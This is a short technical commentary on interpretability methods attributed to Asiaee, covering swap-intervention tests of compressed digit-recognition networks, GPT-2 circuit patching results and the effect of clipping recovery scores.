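Stating which interventions were used is as important as stating how many. In one experiment, Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. To test the compressed network, Asiaee replaced the values of randomly chosen units with their values on another image, and measured how often the original and compressed networks agreed.

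| How the network was compressed | Agreement when each unit has a 10% chance of a swap | Agreement with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Merging units with learned formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Removing the units that vary least | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Removing random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

All three compressions passed a 90% threshold under mild swaps, but none did under severe ones. A claim that a simplified network is faithful is therefore incomplete without a statement of which interventions it covers.

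Asiaee also tested circuits in GPT-2 on the sentences about Mary and John. Patching a circuit of 3 heads recovered 96.4% of the logit difference on average, and patching 13 heads recovered 97.2%. These results show neither that the other ten heads are irrelevant nor that all 13 are necessary.

These averages count negative recovery as 0 and recovery above 1 as 1, because the method needs scores with fixed limits. This can make a component look more useful than it is. A patch that moved half of the pairs halfway towards the donor, and the other half equally far in the opposite direction, would have an average recovery of 0 before this adjustment and 0.25 after it. Asiaee defends the adjustment by arguing that extreme values can come from unnatural activity.

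As Asiaee acknowledges, the statistical guarantee applies to the estimate, not to its interpretation. If a learned direction changes the answer through a dormant pathway, running more patches will give a more precise estimate of that effect, but it will not show that the network uses the direction on ordinary prompts.
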